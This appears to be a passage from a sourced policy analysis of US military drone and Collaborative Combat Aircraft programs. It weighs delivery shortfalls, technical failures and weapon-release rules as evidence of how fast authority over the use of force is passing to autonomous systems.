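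Kumar said that the team chose that mix of ready-to-scale and novel systems knowing that some of the new firms might not reach hundreds or thousands of units in time. The novel systems were supposed to build capacity for later, at some risk to the 2025 count. Sources who spoke to The Washington Times thought this choice had hurt the program, because some of the favored firms had only prototypes. Others said the acquisition process made it hard or impossible to field a system within Hicks's timeline after signing a contract, and some suggested that natural disasters, including wildfires in California, may have interrupted production.

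Small factories are clearly a supply problem, but "only a prototype" could mean that the airframe has no production line or that the drone cannot yet navigate without a pilot. The sources did not say which they meant.

Dependence on Chinese parts is a weaker explanation for Replicator's shortfall than its prominence suggests. The dependence is real. Allen said that almost all processing of most critical minerals, including those in drone batteries, takes place in China and Malaysia. But Kumar thought that Replicator's quantities, though ambitious, "didn't really stress test" the supply chains. Parts seem to have become the main constraint later, when the Pentagon started ordering tens of thousands of drones.

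A parts shortage is usually not evidence of how much authority commanders would give machines, but computer chips are a partial exception. Allen estimated that a chip able to pick out the weak point on a tank would add about $1,000 to a first-person-view drone that costs about $1,000. While such chips are scarce or expensive, manufacturers have a reason to sell drones with less autonomy. The supply problem can then limit what drones can do, though not what commanders would permit. Allen expected the price to fall enough within two years to make such drones common, so it would be a mistake to read the limit as caution about autonomy.

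### Politics and culture

One former official told The Washington Times that the Trump administration treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority" when it took office because the program came from the Biden administration. Another said the services bought fewer drones during the transition and the Defense Innovation Unit had to buy some itself to compensate. The Pentagon later moved the program to a new group under Special Operations Command. If these accounts are accurate, they help explain how a program on track in January could fall short by August. They do not suggest reluctance to use uncrewed weapons, because the same administration announced a much larger drone program that July.

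Culture is harder to classify. Kumar understood Hicks to believe that the Pentagon's trouble with innovation lay "much more" in its culture than in its budgets or legal powers, and Hicks and Sherman describe decades of resistance to uncrewed systems. Their oldest example comes from the Iraq and Afghanistan wars, when Defense Secretary Robert Gates struggled to persuade Air Force leaders that Predator and Reaper drones belonged in the service's future. People flew those aircraft by remote control, so the resistance cannot have been mainly to machines making decisions. Still, of the causes insiders mention other than the technology itself, culture most supports the slow-handover reading, which rests partly on officers' caution.

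Nobody has published an estimate of how much each cause contributed to the gap. The budget delays are documented, but the evidence for the other causes depends on what insiders remember and want others to believe. Supply problems also cannot explain the whole gap. Kumar said that the "real challenge ended up being on the software side".

### Mature systems and existing budget lines

The limits on new programs also determined what kind of test Replicator could be. Because they had two years and no separate funding, the planners looked for systems that were nearly ready and already in the budget. The services nominated candidates, and the team matched them to existing contracts and to needs that commanders had already identified. The program focused much of its effort on factory capacity, unit cost and funding sources.

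This selection left little room for new decision authority. When a drone comes from an existing program, it is usually already settled who operates it and who decides to fire. Two of the four confirmed aircraft are surveillance drones, which in that role make no decision about the use of force. Buying more Switchblades mainly tests whether the manufacturer can build them, so the shortfall is weak evidence about decision authority.

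In the second batch, Hicks required sponsors to pay for any hardware they added but made an exception for software that would let many kinds of uncrewed systems communicate and work together. Kumar said that in August 2023 "we all went to hardware" and that she wished she had thought about software earlier, because thousands of drones are not much help to a commander who can't direct them all. The team spent about six months gathering data from across the Pentagon before developers could use it. This part of Replicator did test autonomy, and its results are more informative than the delivery count. However, software that lets drones coordinate doesn't determine whether a person must approve each attack.

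### Drone Dominance: a later program with public records

The Pentagon's next big drone purchase, the Drone Dominance Program, is far better documented than Replicator because a public website tracks its orders. The two-year, $1.1 billion program buys small one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they strike. Companies compete in a series of trials called Gauntlets, where military operators fly their drones, and the best performers win orders. The first trial took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026. Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, had told the Senate to expect about $150 million in orders for 30,000 drones, or $5,000 each, cheap enough to treat them as ammunition.

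Counts of the drones ordered under the Drone Dominance Program differ. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said "we have ordered 30,000", according to the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026). (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) The tracking website showed only 20,000 on order that month, partly because the third-place company had not yet received a contract, according to Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026). By August 25 the website showed 22,320, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026).

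| | June 2026 | August 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered, according to the tracker | 20,000 | 22,320 |
| Shipped or delivered | 2,960 | 13,440 |
| Share of tracked orders | 15% | 60% |
| Companies that had shipped or delivered their full order | 1 | 3 |

Each company received an order for 1,500 to 3,000 drones, depending on its rank. The Pentagon wanted half of them within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. More than five months after the competition, the companies had delivered 60% of what the tracker showed on order, or 45% of the 30,000 that officials had announced. The shortfall was serious but closing quickly, as deliveries had more than quadrupled since June.

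Neros, which had specialized early in mass production, was the first to finish. It had shipped all 2,400 of its drones by June, when the military had accepted only 1,040, and Inside Unmanned Systems dates the completed delivery to early July. The Pentagon rewarded it with an order for 2,000 more. By late August two others had caught up, Ukrainian Defense Drones Corp with 2,000 drones and Griffon Aerospace with 1,920. Most of the remaining companies had delivered about half.

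Delivered drones still had to pass inspection. The tracker listed all the drones delivered by Ukrainian Defense Drones Corp, Skycutter and ModalAI as pending inspection. Inside Unmanned Systems suggests that inspectors may have found problems with components or that the paperwork was slow. In either case, a company could complete its order before any of its drones had passed inspection or reached a squad.

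According to the magazine, the delays are probably due to a shortage of parts that American law allows the military to use. Sensors, motors, batteries, chips, speed controllers and navigation systems are all scarce when Chinese suppliers are excluded. Russia and Ukraine, which use cheap Chinese parts, build millions of such drones a year. The Pentagon is trying to increase the supply, partly through an $800 million loan to PDW, the maker of Replicator's C-100, to produce components.

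Officials knew about the shortage when they designed the program. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, they intended the orders to exceed what the parts industry could support, in order to draw in new suppliers. Drone Dominance is therefore a case of a keen buyer ordering more than factories can build, and its delays, if they are evidence at all, point slightly toward authority growing fast. That evidence is weak, because wanting drones that soldiers fly through a headset is different from wanting drones that select targets. The Pentagon describes the 200,000 drones it wants by 2027 as "artificial intelligence-enabled", but that phrase covers anything from steadier flight to automatic target selection.

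The results officials publicized from the second Gauntlet, held in Colorado in August, also concerned performance and production. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reported that all 11 models tested at long distance flew 15 kilometers, while only 24% of the drones in the first Gauntlet had flown 10. The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners, and officials called these drones cheaper, more capable and less dependent on foreign suppliers. An order that large will strain the parts industry, which had not yet filled the previous order.

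On paper, total deliveries across the Pentagon's drone programs have passed what Replicator promised. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that one office had delivered more than 25,000 systems to US forces in the Middle East that year for about $782 million, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). More than 24,000 of these were counter-drone systems, supplied through the task force that had absorbed Replicator's second round. The rest were about 1,300 one-way attack drones and 100 uncrewed boats and undersea vehicles. The announcement gave no information about what these systems may do without a human decision, so the larger total is no better evidence of fast growth in their authority than Replicator's hundreds are of slow growth.

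## Shortfalls caused by autonomy that did not work

Late budgets and scarce parts explain only some of Replicator's trouble. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 26, 2025, that the program had also suffered technical failures (DroneXL, 2025). People familiar with the program told the Journal that some systems were unreliable, that the military had struggled to work out how to use others, and that the Pentagon had trouble finding software that could control large numbers of drones from different makers. If failures like these kept drones out of service, the shortfall is better evidence for the slow-handover reading.

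### How a failed test holds authority back

A hypothetical drone boat patrols a strait and picks out hostile vessels. In a trial, its software labels a fishing boat as a patrol craft. The officer responsible doesn't know how often this will happen or what causes it, and would have to answer for an attack on the wrong vessel, so the officer lets the boat patrol but has a person confirm every contact. If the boat also strays off course, the officer may order remote control for the whole trip. The warship captain in Steckler's study who put off an AI-based update in 2024 acted on doubt alone, so a recorded failure should give an officer more reason for caution.

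A single failure can be enough to remove a permission, but restoring it takes a long run of successes. To be 95% confident that the software mislabels fewer than 1 in 100 vessels, testers need 299 correct identifications in a row. Software that was wrong exactly 1% of the time would have a 5% chance of such a run (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05). If the testers allow one error, they need 473 identifications. Even these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use, and both assumptions are doubtful in war.

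A shortage of vehicles can therefore delay a grant of authority even when the autonomy works. If each boat completes one useful trial a week, 30 boats reach 299 trials in ten weeks, while three boats take nearly two years. One-way attack drones are harder to test because each live trial destroys the drone. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* puts the price of a Switchblade 600 at well over $100,000, so 299 live shots would cost at least $30 million and use up much of a stock that numbers in the hundreds. Developers could save most of those drones by testing recognition software on recorded video or on flights that stop short of impact.

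David Berger, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, told the Brookings audience that the services must also set aside drones for training, or troops will see them for the first time in the field. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reported that most commercial firms also lack access to test space with the conditions their products might face in use. These points count only modestly against the separate-causes reading, because a few hundred drones are enough for a great deal of testing if the military chooses to use them for it.

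Faults differ in how much they should affect authority:

| What fails | What a cautious commander restricts | Bearing on authority over force |
|---|---|---|
| Rudder, engine or launcher | How often the unit uses the system | Almost none |
| Radio link | Missions where the enemy can jam the link | Unclear, since more autonomy is one possible remedy |
| Navigation | Trips without a person watching | Some, because a lost drone may attack in the wrong place |
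| Target recognition | Attacks on targets that the software picks | Direct |
| Operator training | All use until crews have practiced | Temporary |

### Faults in Replicator's drones

In August 2025 Frank Donovan, the general who was taking over Replicator, attended part of an event in California meant to showcase the program's technology. According to participants who spoke to the Journal, the rudder failed on a boat made by BlackSea Technologies, and the boat drifted away. A possible problem with launch tubes delayed an Anduril drone's launch. On several boats, the software misidentified objects or failed to identify them. Only these identification failures give a commander a direct reason to keep humans selecting targets. Some participants still called the exercise a success and regarded mishaps as a normal part of taking risks. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, conceded that the program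 could have gone better but told the Journal, "I don't think it was that bad."

The Journal's sources also said that three of the dozen or so systems chosen for Replicator were unfinished or only a concept at the time, and that some vehicles needed extensive work before they could operate autonomously. The second point matters more here because it indicates that software was evidently delayed for some vehicles. Other insiders had complained of mere prototypes without saying whether production or software was delayed.

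An Army intelligence center's analysis suggested that the Switchblade would be vulnerable where an enemy jammed its communications. AeroVironment, the drone's maker, replied that years of work in Ukraine had made it much better at coping with electronic warfare. According to the Journal's sources, however, the Army declined to buy the newer models for Replicator because they would have caused delays. If that is right, the deadline led the Army to accept drones that units had more reason to distrust. Delivering more of them would have reduced the shortfall without increasing anyone's confidence in the weapon.

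The causes of some crashes are unknown. Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, describes an Altius that fell uncontrolled from 2.4 kilometers over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, another that spiraled into the ground, and a Ghost-X helicopter drone that fell during Army training in Germany in January 2025. Both models belong to families that Replicator bought. Anduril told Reuters that the failures the agency had documented were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. A broken part, bad flight software or a lost signal could cause an uncontrolled fall. Any of these would make a unit reluctant to fly the drone, but a broken part would not be evidence of whether the drone could tell a tank from a truck.

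Combat users disagree about Anduril's Altius drone. Soldiers with Ukraine's security service stopped using it in 2024 after finding that it crashed and missed targets, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. But DroneXL (2025) reported in November that, according to Britain's defense ministry, Ukraine's navy has "expressed their satisfaction" with the drones Britain supplied. The two services may have used them in very different conditions. DroneXL also points out that the Pentagon kept buying from Anduril, so these failures did not end the Pentagon's interest.

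Trouble using a drone can also come from the military unit operating it rather than the drone itself. Belfer Center's *Is Replicator Replicable?* argues that the services must change doctrine, organization and training before newly delivered equipment is fully operational. The Journal's sources said that Navy officers had pushed for hundreds of BlackSea's boats without clearly understanding their technical limits, and that the boats were unsuited to complex, long-range missions in the Pacific. If the boats lack the range for those missions, better software would not fix the problem.

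### The Navy's drone boats

The Navy's trials off California in 2025 provide the best-documented failures of autonomy. In May, more than a dozen boats using Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, failed during one exercise, according to TechCrunch's summary of The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). Personnel towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the follow-up report, in which four sailors accused the company's representatives of misguiding the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software configuration. The Navy maintained that it had handled the exercise safely.

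Two more accidents followed that summer. In one, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. In the other, a drone boat stalled in July and a second ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, Reuters reported on August 20, 2025. Saronic had built one of the boats and BlackSea the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the second boat approaching at high speed, hitting a wave and riding up over the drifting boat.

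A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents stemmed from software failures combined with human error. The software failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The fault therefore lay partly in how two companies' products were integrated, and each product might have worked well alone. That distinction matters little to a commander at sea, because a boat that cannot avoid a stationary vessel is unfit to operate unsupervised, let alone to fire weapons.

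The Defense Innovation Unit responded by indefinitely pausing a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the vessels, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. An L3Harris executive said the company "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product. The Pentagon would not discuss the pause or the cause of the accidents, and Saronic, BlackSea and the Navy declined to comment on the accidents.

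The sailors' warning and the paused contract are good evidence that failures make the people around a system trust it less, which is the first part of the skeptical argument. The final step, from lost trust to narrower permission to use force, is much harder to document. No one has publicly reported a commander withdrawing a boat's permission to select targets after these trials. Probably none of the boats had that permission, so the failures more plausibly delayed a grant of authority than reversed one.

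Remote control makes that delay easier to tolerate. Reuters notes that Ukraine's drone boats, which have driven back Russia's Black Sea Fleet, are mainly remote-controlled and cost about $250,000 each. The US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command and cost up to a few million dollars each. If its autonomous boats keep colliding, a navy could switch them to remote control and still have a useful weapon, at least within radio range. Across the Pacific, where distance and jamming make remote control less dependable, it might have to choose between trusting the software and leaving the boats in port.

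The boats' failures also can't explain all of the Navy's slowness. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) attributes it to leadership and organization. GAO finished the classified version of that audit in March 2025, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO*, so auditors had found slow adoption before any of these accidents.

### Software for mixed fleets

According to Hicks and Sherman, the coordinating software in Replicator's second batch had to work with a mixed fleet in several domains while an enemy contested the area. To operate this way, the drones have to exchange positions and sensor data in a common format, divide up tasks, and reassign them when the enemy destroys a drone or cuts a link. The Congressional Research Service judged in September 2025 that this kind of swarming would probably require further advances in AI, networks or both.

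In Project Kahuna, an early trial held in the Pacific in 2024, Anduril's software connected drones from different manufacturers. The drones sometimes had trouble coordinating and performing tasks when out of the operator's sight, according to people who described the exercise to the Journal. It is unclear whether the radio links or the software's decisions were at fault, and the two are hard to tell apart when a drone loses contact with the group and then does nothing useful.

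A year later Kumar, the Defense Innovation Unit's former second-in-command, said of mixed swarms, "We're not there yet." Kumar saw a "step change" in complexity above about 30 systems but did not explain why. Part of the reason may be the number of possible interactions. Thirty drones form 435 pairs that could collide or give each other conflicting data, while 300 drones form 44,850, about a hundred times as many. Good software avoids checking every pair, but testers still have far more combinations to consider.

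Management of the software also caused problems. The Journal's sources said the military repeatedly changed the software on BlackSea's boats, which raised costs and caused setbacks. Kumar asked who in the Pentagon would own and maintain a shared software layer, since the services normally buy their own equipment. Such problems leave too little time to make the software reliable.

The failures in Replicator's coordination software are probably the most relevant of its technical failures to upward creep. Software that allocates hundreds of drones among dozens of targets over a night is close to planning a campaign, even if a person has approved the list of targets. As long as the software loses track of its drones, commanders will have to do more of the allocation themselves.

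The Pentagon has since made this software a priority. Defense One (2026) describes the group that took over Replicator as moving from a hardware-first effort to permanent funding focused on software. In January 2026, the Pentagon opened the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator competition for software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet, and on November 19 it announced that the program had advanced (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). An official involved said the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". In September 2026, the Navy also reported success with a tool that shares mission-planning information with autonomous aircraft (Ceder, *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*, 2026). Announcements from the buyer are weak evidence of reliability,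 but they suggest that the failures of 2024 and 2025 led the Pentagon to spend more on coordination rather than give up on it.

### How long a failure counts

A new rudder design has to be installed on each boat, whereas a software update can reach the whole fleet in days. The faults that most directly affect how much authority commanders give the boats, such as poor target recognition, may therefore be among the quickest to fix. The main weakness of the skeptical argument is that a failed test in 2025, though decent evidence of what commanders would permit that year, is much weaker evidence of what they would permit in 2028.

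In the earlier worked example, a shortfall known to be caused by a problem with autonomy raised the probability of slow growth from 50% to 75%. Suppose engineers have an 80% chance of fixing the fault within three years, and that a fault, once fixed, is no longer evidence about authority. The probability of slow growth three years ahead is then only 55% (0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 50%). If the chance of a fix is 30%, it is 68%.

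The lower chance is defensible for the Pentagon. Allen, Replicator's former director, said at Brookings that Ukraine pushed out software updates in days or weeks, while the Defense Department typically took months or years. An update can also introduce new errors, so testers may have to repeat many of those 299 identifications before they can rely on it. Patches can't fix every fault, either. Allen argued in August 2025 that almost all AI methods of the time performed very poorly in situations outside their training data, and that war is full of such situations. This weakness is a better long-term argument for slow growth than any single accident, though only if it persists. Allen expected machines to take over more of the work of destroying a tank, while people kept the decision to send the machines.

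Results since the accidents suggest a recovery. In October 2025, the shipbuilder HII and Shield AI ran Shield AI's autonomy software on an HII boat in a three-day trial, which the companies called a success (Rahmat, *HII, Shield AI mark first integrated autonomy test on Romulus USV*, 2025). In August 2026, HII announced that the Defense Innovation Unit had recognized the completion of its project for a small drone boat running HII's own software (Seapower Magazine, *HII/MetalCraft Marine Autonomous ROMULUS USV with HII Autonomy*, 2026). Seven companies began testing uncrewed systems at sea that summer (The Maritime Executive, *Prototype Warfare*, 2026).

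In September 2026, the Navy chose three firms to build 30 medium-sized uncrewed vessels at around $40 million each, or about $1.2 billion in all, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs*. A month later Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats*, reported that one of the Navy's drone boats was deploying for the first time. Medium vessels are a different class from the speedboats that collided, so this does not prove that anyone fixed the earlier faults. But it does show that the summer's accidents did not put the Navy off autonomous vessels for long. A skeptic can fairly answer that buying and deploying a vessel is far from letting it choose what to attack.

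The skeptical argument also depends on someone observing the failures. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide efforts to test and evaluate major weapons and to assess the risk to civilians. With less testing, fewer faults will be found before a system reaches a unit. Commanders might then grant a drone more authority because they have seen no failures, even though it fails as often as before.

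## Aircraft and autonomy schedules in the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program, which is to supply uncrewed jets as wingmen for crewed fighters, has met its main dates so far, and in June 2026 the service ordered production aircraft four months early. The Air Force maintains that only a human may decide to release a weapon, so early delivery would not by itself give the jets more authority. If Replicator's shortfall were a sign of caution about machine decisions, the early CCA order would have to be a sign of haste by the same reasoning.

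### Makers, numbers and money

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) describes large jets whose AI-driven software would take direction from human pilots. The Air Force gave initial contracts to five companies in January 2024 and that April chose two of them, General Atomics (FQ-42) and Anduril (FQ-44), to build test aircraft. (Prototypes have a Y in front of the designation.) It has since ordered both aircraft. The first fleet's main mission will be air-to-air combat, according to *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026).

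The Air Force eventually wants about 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft. An official explained in 2023 that this number assumed two for each of roughly 500 advanced crewed fighters, so it reflects how many fighters need wingmen rather than how much the software can do. In 2024 the service planned to order more than 100 over five years in the first round, Increment 1. By June 2026 it planned to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade. That September it set a goal of at least 500 by 2032, as Trevithick (2026) reported in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. The Air Force has mostly brought purchases forward. The long-run total has barely changed since 2024, when *Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen* (Albon, 2024) gave it as at least 1,000 by the late 2030s.

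The new goal will be hard to meet. Growing from 150 aircraft at the end of the decade to 500 in 2032 means adding 350 in two or three years, or roughly 115 to 175 a year. The Air Force hopes to buy about 100 F-35 fighters a year by 2030 and asked for 38 in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026). The uncrewed jets are much cheaper, and General Atomics has brought in a Boeing subsidiary to help expand production (Trevithick, *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted*, 2026). Even so, a miss seems quite likely for ordinary manufacturing reasons. A fleet of 300 in 2032 would be 40% short of the goal, yet twice the size of the fleet the Air Force was planning in June 2026 for the end of the decade.

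The program has also had less trouble getting funded than Replicator did. The full-year continuing resolution for fiscal 2025, which hurt Replicator, provided $711.7 million for CCA development, more than the roughly $557 million requested. For fiscal 2026 the Air Force identified $804.4 million, compared with $494.9 million in the five-year plan given in the January 2025 edition of the same Congressional Research Service brief. For 2027 the service requested $996.5 million to begin production, $150 million toward 2028 purchases and about $1.37 billion for development, according to Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026).

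The budget documents did not list how many aircraft the money would buy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. The unit price is classified, but in the magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programs, put it at no more than a third of an F-35's, or roughly under $30 million. At $30 million each, the production request would buy about 33 aircraft if all of it were spent on aircraft.

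### The position in December 2026

The original schedule called for a production decision in fiscal 2026 and a fully operational capability before the end of the decade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2024). The Air Force has met the first date, and the second is still some years away. By the end of July 2026, the first Ohio-built FQ-44, which Anduril calls the Fury, had left the production line, and General Atomics had begun manufacturing the FQ-42, according to Ryan's *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (2026).

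As far as public reports show, no front-line unit had received a production aircraft by early December. An experimental unit has been trying out prototypes, and Air Combat Command announced in April 2026 that it had finished an exercise with them at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Aircraft are on order and in production, but it is too early to say whether the program will have a shortfall.

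The evidence that the CCA program is ahead of schedule comes mainly from the Air Force. GAO's 2026 assessment of 104 costly programs has no separate entry for the CCA, so it does not provide an independent check on the schedule. The claim is believable because the contracts came in the fiscal year that officials had named two years earlier. But GAO has found that other programs keep their final dates while postponing the steps before them, which is a reason not to take the 2030 date for granted.

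The program's one serious accident came on April 6, 2026, when a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (General Atomics, 2026) explains that the autopilot had miscalculated the jet's weight and center of gravity. The company's president told Aviation Week that the autopilot was a new, high-performance design for this aircraft (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). Ground testing continued after the crash, but the YFQ-42A did not fly again until May 21.

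This crash is hard to classify. An autopilot is an autonomous function, so the six lost weeks technically had an autonomy cause. But the fault concerned how the aircraft balanced, and a crewed jet with computerized flight controls could have a similar error. The crash gives a commander very little evidence about whether the aircraft can tell a friendly fighter from a hostile one. It also did not make the Air Force noticeably more cautious. Helfrich told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", and the Air Force placed its production order the following month.

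### Software sold separately

The Air Force buys the airframe and the mission autonomy, the software that carries out the tactical task, under separate contracts. It calls this "software sold separately" in its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. A third component, the flight software, keeps the jet in the air. YFQ-42As used flight software, not mission software, when they took off and landed at the push of a button, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*.

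Mission software connects to the aircraft through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a technical standard that the government owns and every vendor must follow. Software written to the standard should run on either company's jet. The first flight tests began by February 2026 and used mission software from companies other than the aircraft makers, with RTX Collins software on the YFQ-42 and Shield AI software on the YFQ-44, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026).

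In June 2026 the Air Force set up a six-year pool of six vendors: the two aircraft makers, Collins, Shield AI, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. It funded Anduril, Collins and Shield AI for the first of two six-month competitions and expects to choose a primary provider by summer 2027, but it can still license software from any of the six at any time. The full license fee depends on whether the software meets its operators' needs. If the Air Force published how much of that fee it paid, the figure would be better evidence of pilots' trust than the number of jets.

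Because of this separation, the delivery count is a poor guide to what the fleet can do. The Air Force can replace the software without buying new aircraft, so the jets' autonomy could increase sharply in a year when no new ones arrive. The aircraft and the software can also fall behind independently. If the aircraft are late, finished software has to wait or fly on another aircraft that meets the standard. If the software is late, 150 jets could arrive on time and fly with a simpler version, and the program would still meet its delivery target.

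### From first flight to first missile

The two schedules look like this side by side:

| Date | Airframes and weapons | Autonomy and control |
|---|---|---|
| April–July 2024 | General Atomics and Anduril win contracts for test aircraft | Five firms win work on autonomy software |
| August–October 2025 | YFQ-42A flies in August and YFQ-44A in October | Makers test their flight software |
| February 2026 | YFQ-44A carries an inert AIM-120, an air-to-air missile | Collins and Shield AI software is in semi-autonomous flight tests |
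| April–May 2026 | YFQ-42A crashes and the type stops flying for six weeks | General Atomics corrects the autopilot |
| June 2026 | Both makers win production contracts | Six vendors join the software pool |
| July 2026 | First Ohio-built Fury leaves the line; YFQ-44A fires a live AIM-120 | An operator assigns the target and the aircraft carries out the firing sequence |
| September–October 2026 | FQ-42A flies with crewed fighters | An F-22 pilot directs an FQ-44 from the cockpit |
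| December 2026 | Report of a YFQ-42A launching an AIM-120 from its internal bay | No new milestone |
| Planned | More than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and at least 500 by 2032 | Primary mission software provider by summer 2027 |

Anduril's jet took nine months to go from its first flight to its first missile launch. The General Atomics jet took about fifteen, as Singsit (2026) reported in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. The crash accounts for only six weeks of the difference. Anduril's jet also launched its missile from under a wing rather than from an internal bay, which is a different engineering task, so the gap is not evidence that either company's autonomy is better. Both launches took place in 2026, and the Air Force and General Atomics had said in July that the second would happen that year.

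The public record of the autonomy work is thinner, giving the dates when vendors won contracts and when their software first flew but hardly anything about how well the software performed. *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that, as of September 2026, realistic trials of jets and pilots working as a team had not yet taken place. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reported that an airborne F-22 pilot gave an FQ-44 high-level directives the next month. This is a real step in autonomy, because an aircraft that receives a broad instruction has to work out more of the details itself.

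The first production aircraft left the factory about a year before the Air Force expects to choose its main supplier of mission software. If that choice is delayed until 2028, the software will be late, though the airframes may still be on time.

### What the aircraft may decide

In its announcement of the July missile test, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force restated its rule that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and said the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same announcement, Gen. Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most critical weapon programs, said the tests showed that the jets "can execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

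These apparently conflicting statements concern different steps. The UK Defence Journal's *US Air Force drone fires AIM-120 in live test* describes an arrangement in which a human sets the parameters and authorizes the shot, and onboard automation then carries out parts of the sequence. According to a statement by Anduril executive Mark Shushnar, quoted by Trevithick, the jet took off, Anduril's Lattice software received a track of a simulated target, an operator told the aircraft to engage it, and the aircraft fired. The aircraft apparently did not have to find or identify the target, so the test provided almost no evidence that it could choose what to fire at, though it was good evidence that the jet can fire on command.

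The Air Force's rule is a policy, which officials can change by issuing a new one. A technical limit stays in place until someone alters the aircraft's hardware or software. For example, a jet would have a technical limit on its authority if it could not launch a missile without a coded signal from an operator for each shot. The July announcement does not indicate whether the CCA has such a limit. White's remark suggests that the need for human approval is the main constraint on the aircraft completing the firing sequence on its own. The limit on choosing targets may still be technical, since no public test has shown the software reliably picking out hostile aircraft.

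With software sold separately, though, even a technical limit may not last long. Replacing the mission software can remove a limit written into it, but one built into the weapon's wiring would be harder to undo. The risk of creep therefore depends partly on which kind of limit the aircraft has, if it has either.

"Pilot-defined parameters" could also cover very different amounts of authority for the aircraft. One pilot might mark a single radar track and let the aircraft fire once the target comes within 40 kilometers. Another might mark a block of sky and let the aircraft fire at anything hostile inside it for the next ten minutes. In the second case the aircraft, rather than the pilot, would select the target, which would make it an autonomous weapon system under Pentagon Directive 3000.09. White's phrase alone does not forbid this, but the Air Force's stated rule appears to.

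The directive and the Air Force use "semi-autonomous" differently. In the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. In the Air Force's semi-autonomous flight tests, software does some of the flying. A jet could fly with almost no human input and still be a semi-autonomous weapon, so progress in flight tests does not imply progress toward permission to attack.

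Some people expect pressure on the rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that future CCAs may respond to changes in battle faster and more effectively than human operators, and it suggests that Congress weigh the risks and benefits of relying more heavily on autonomy. The Air Force has not announced any plan to relax the rule.

### What delays, cuts and on-time delivery would show

If engine shortages delayed the airframes in 2029, that would be almost no evidence that the handover to autonomy is slow, because a supply delay is about equally likely whether the handover is slow or fast. With the goal now at 500, a shortage of jets might even be slight evidence of haste.

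A cut in the number of CCAs is harder to interpret, because the law favors crewed fighters. Through October 1, 2026, Congress required the Air Force to keep at least 1,145 combat-ready crewed fighters, and in May the service had 1,098. The House's defense policy bill for 2027 and the Senate committee's version would both require 1,369 by the end of 2030, using a broader count that includes backup aircraft but excludes CCAs. If either became law, an Air Force short of money would have a legal reason to protect its crewed fighters and cut CCAs.

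The exclusion may partly reflect distrust of machines, since the services have cut back uncrewed combat aircraft before, as the Navy did with its strike drone. But that distrust would mostly concern whether an uncrewed jet can substitute for a piloted fighter. A legislator could doubt that it can and have no opinion on whether the jet should choose its own targets.

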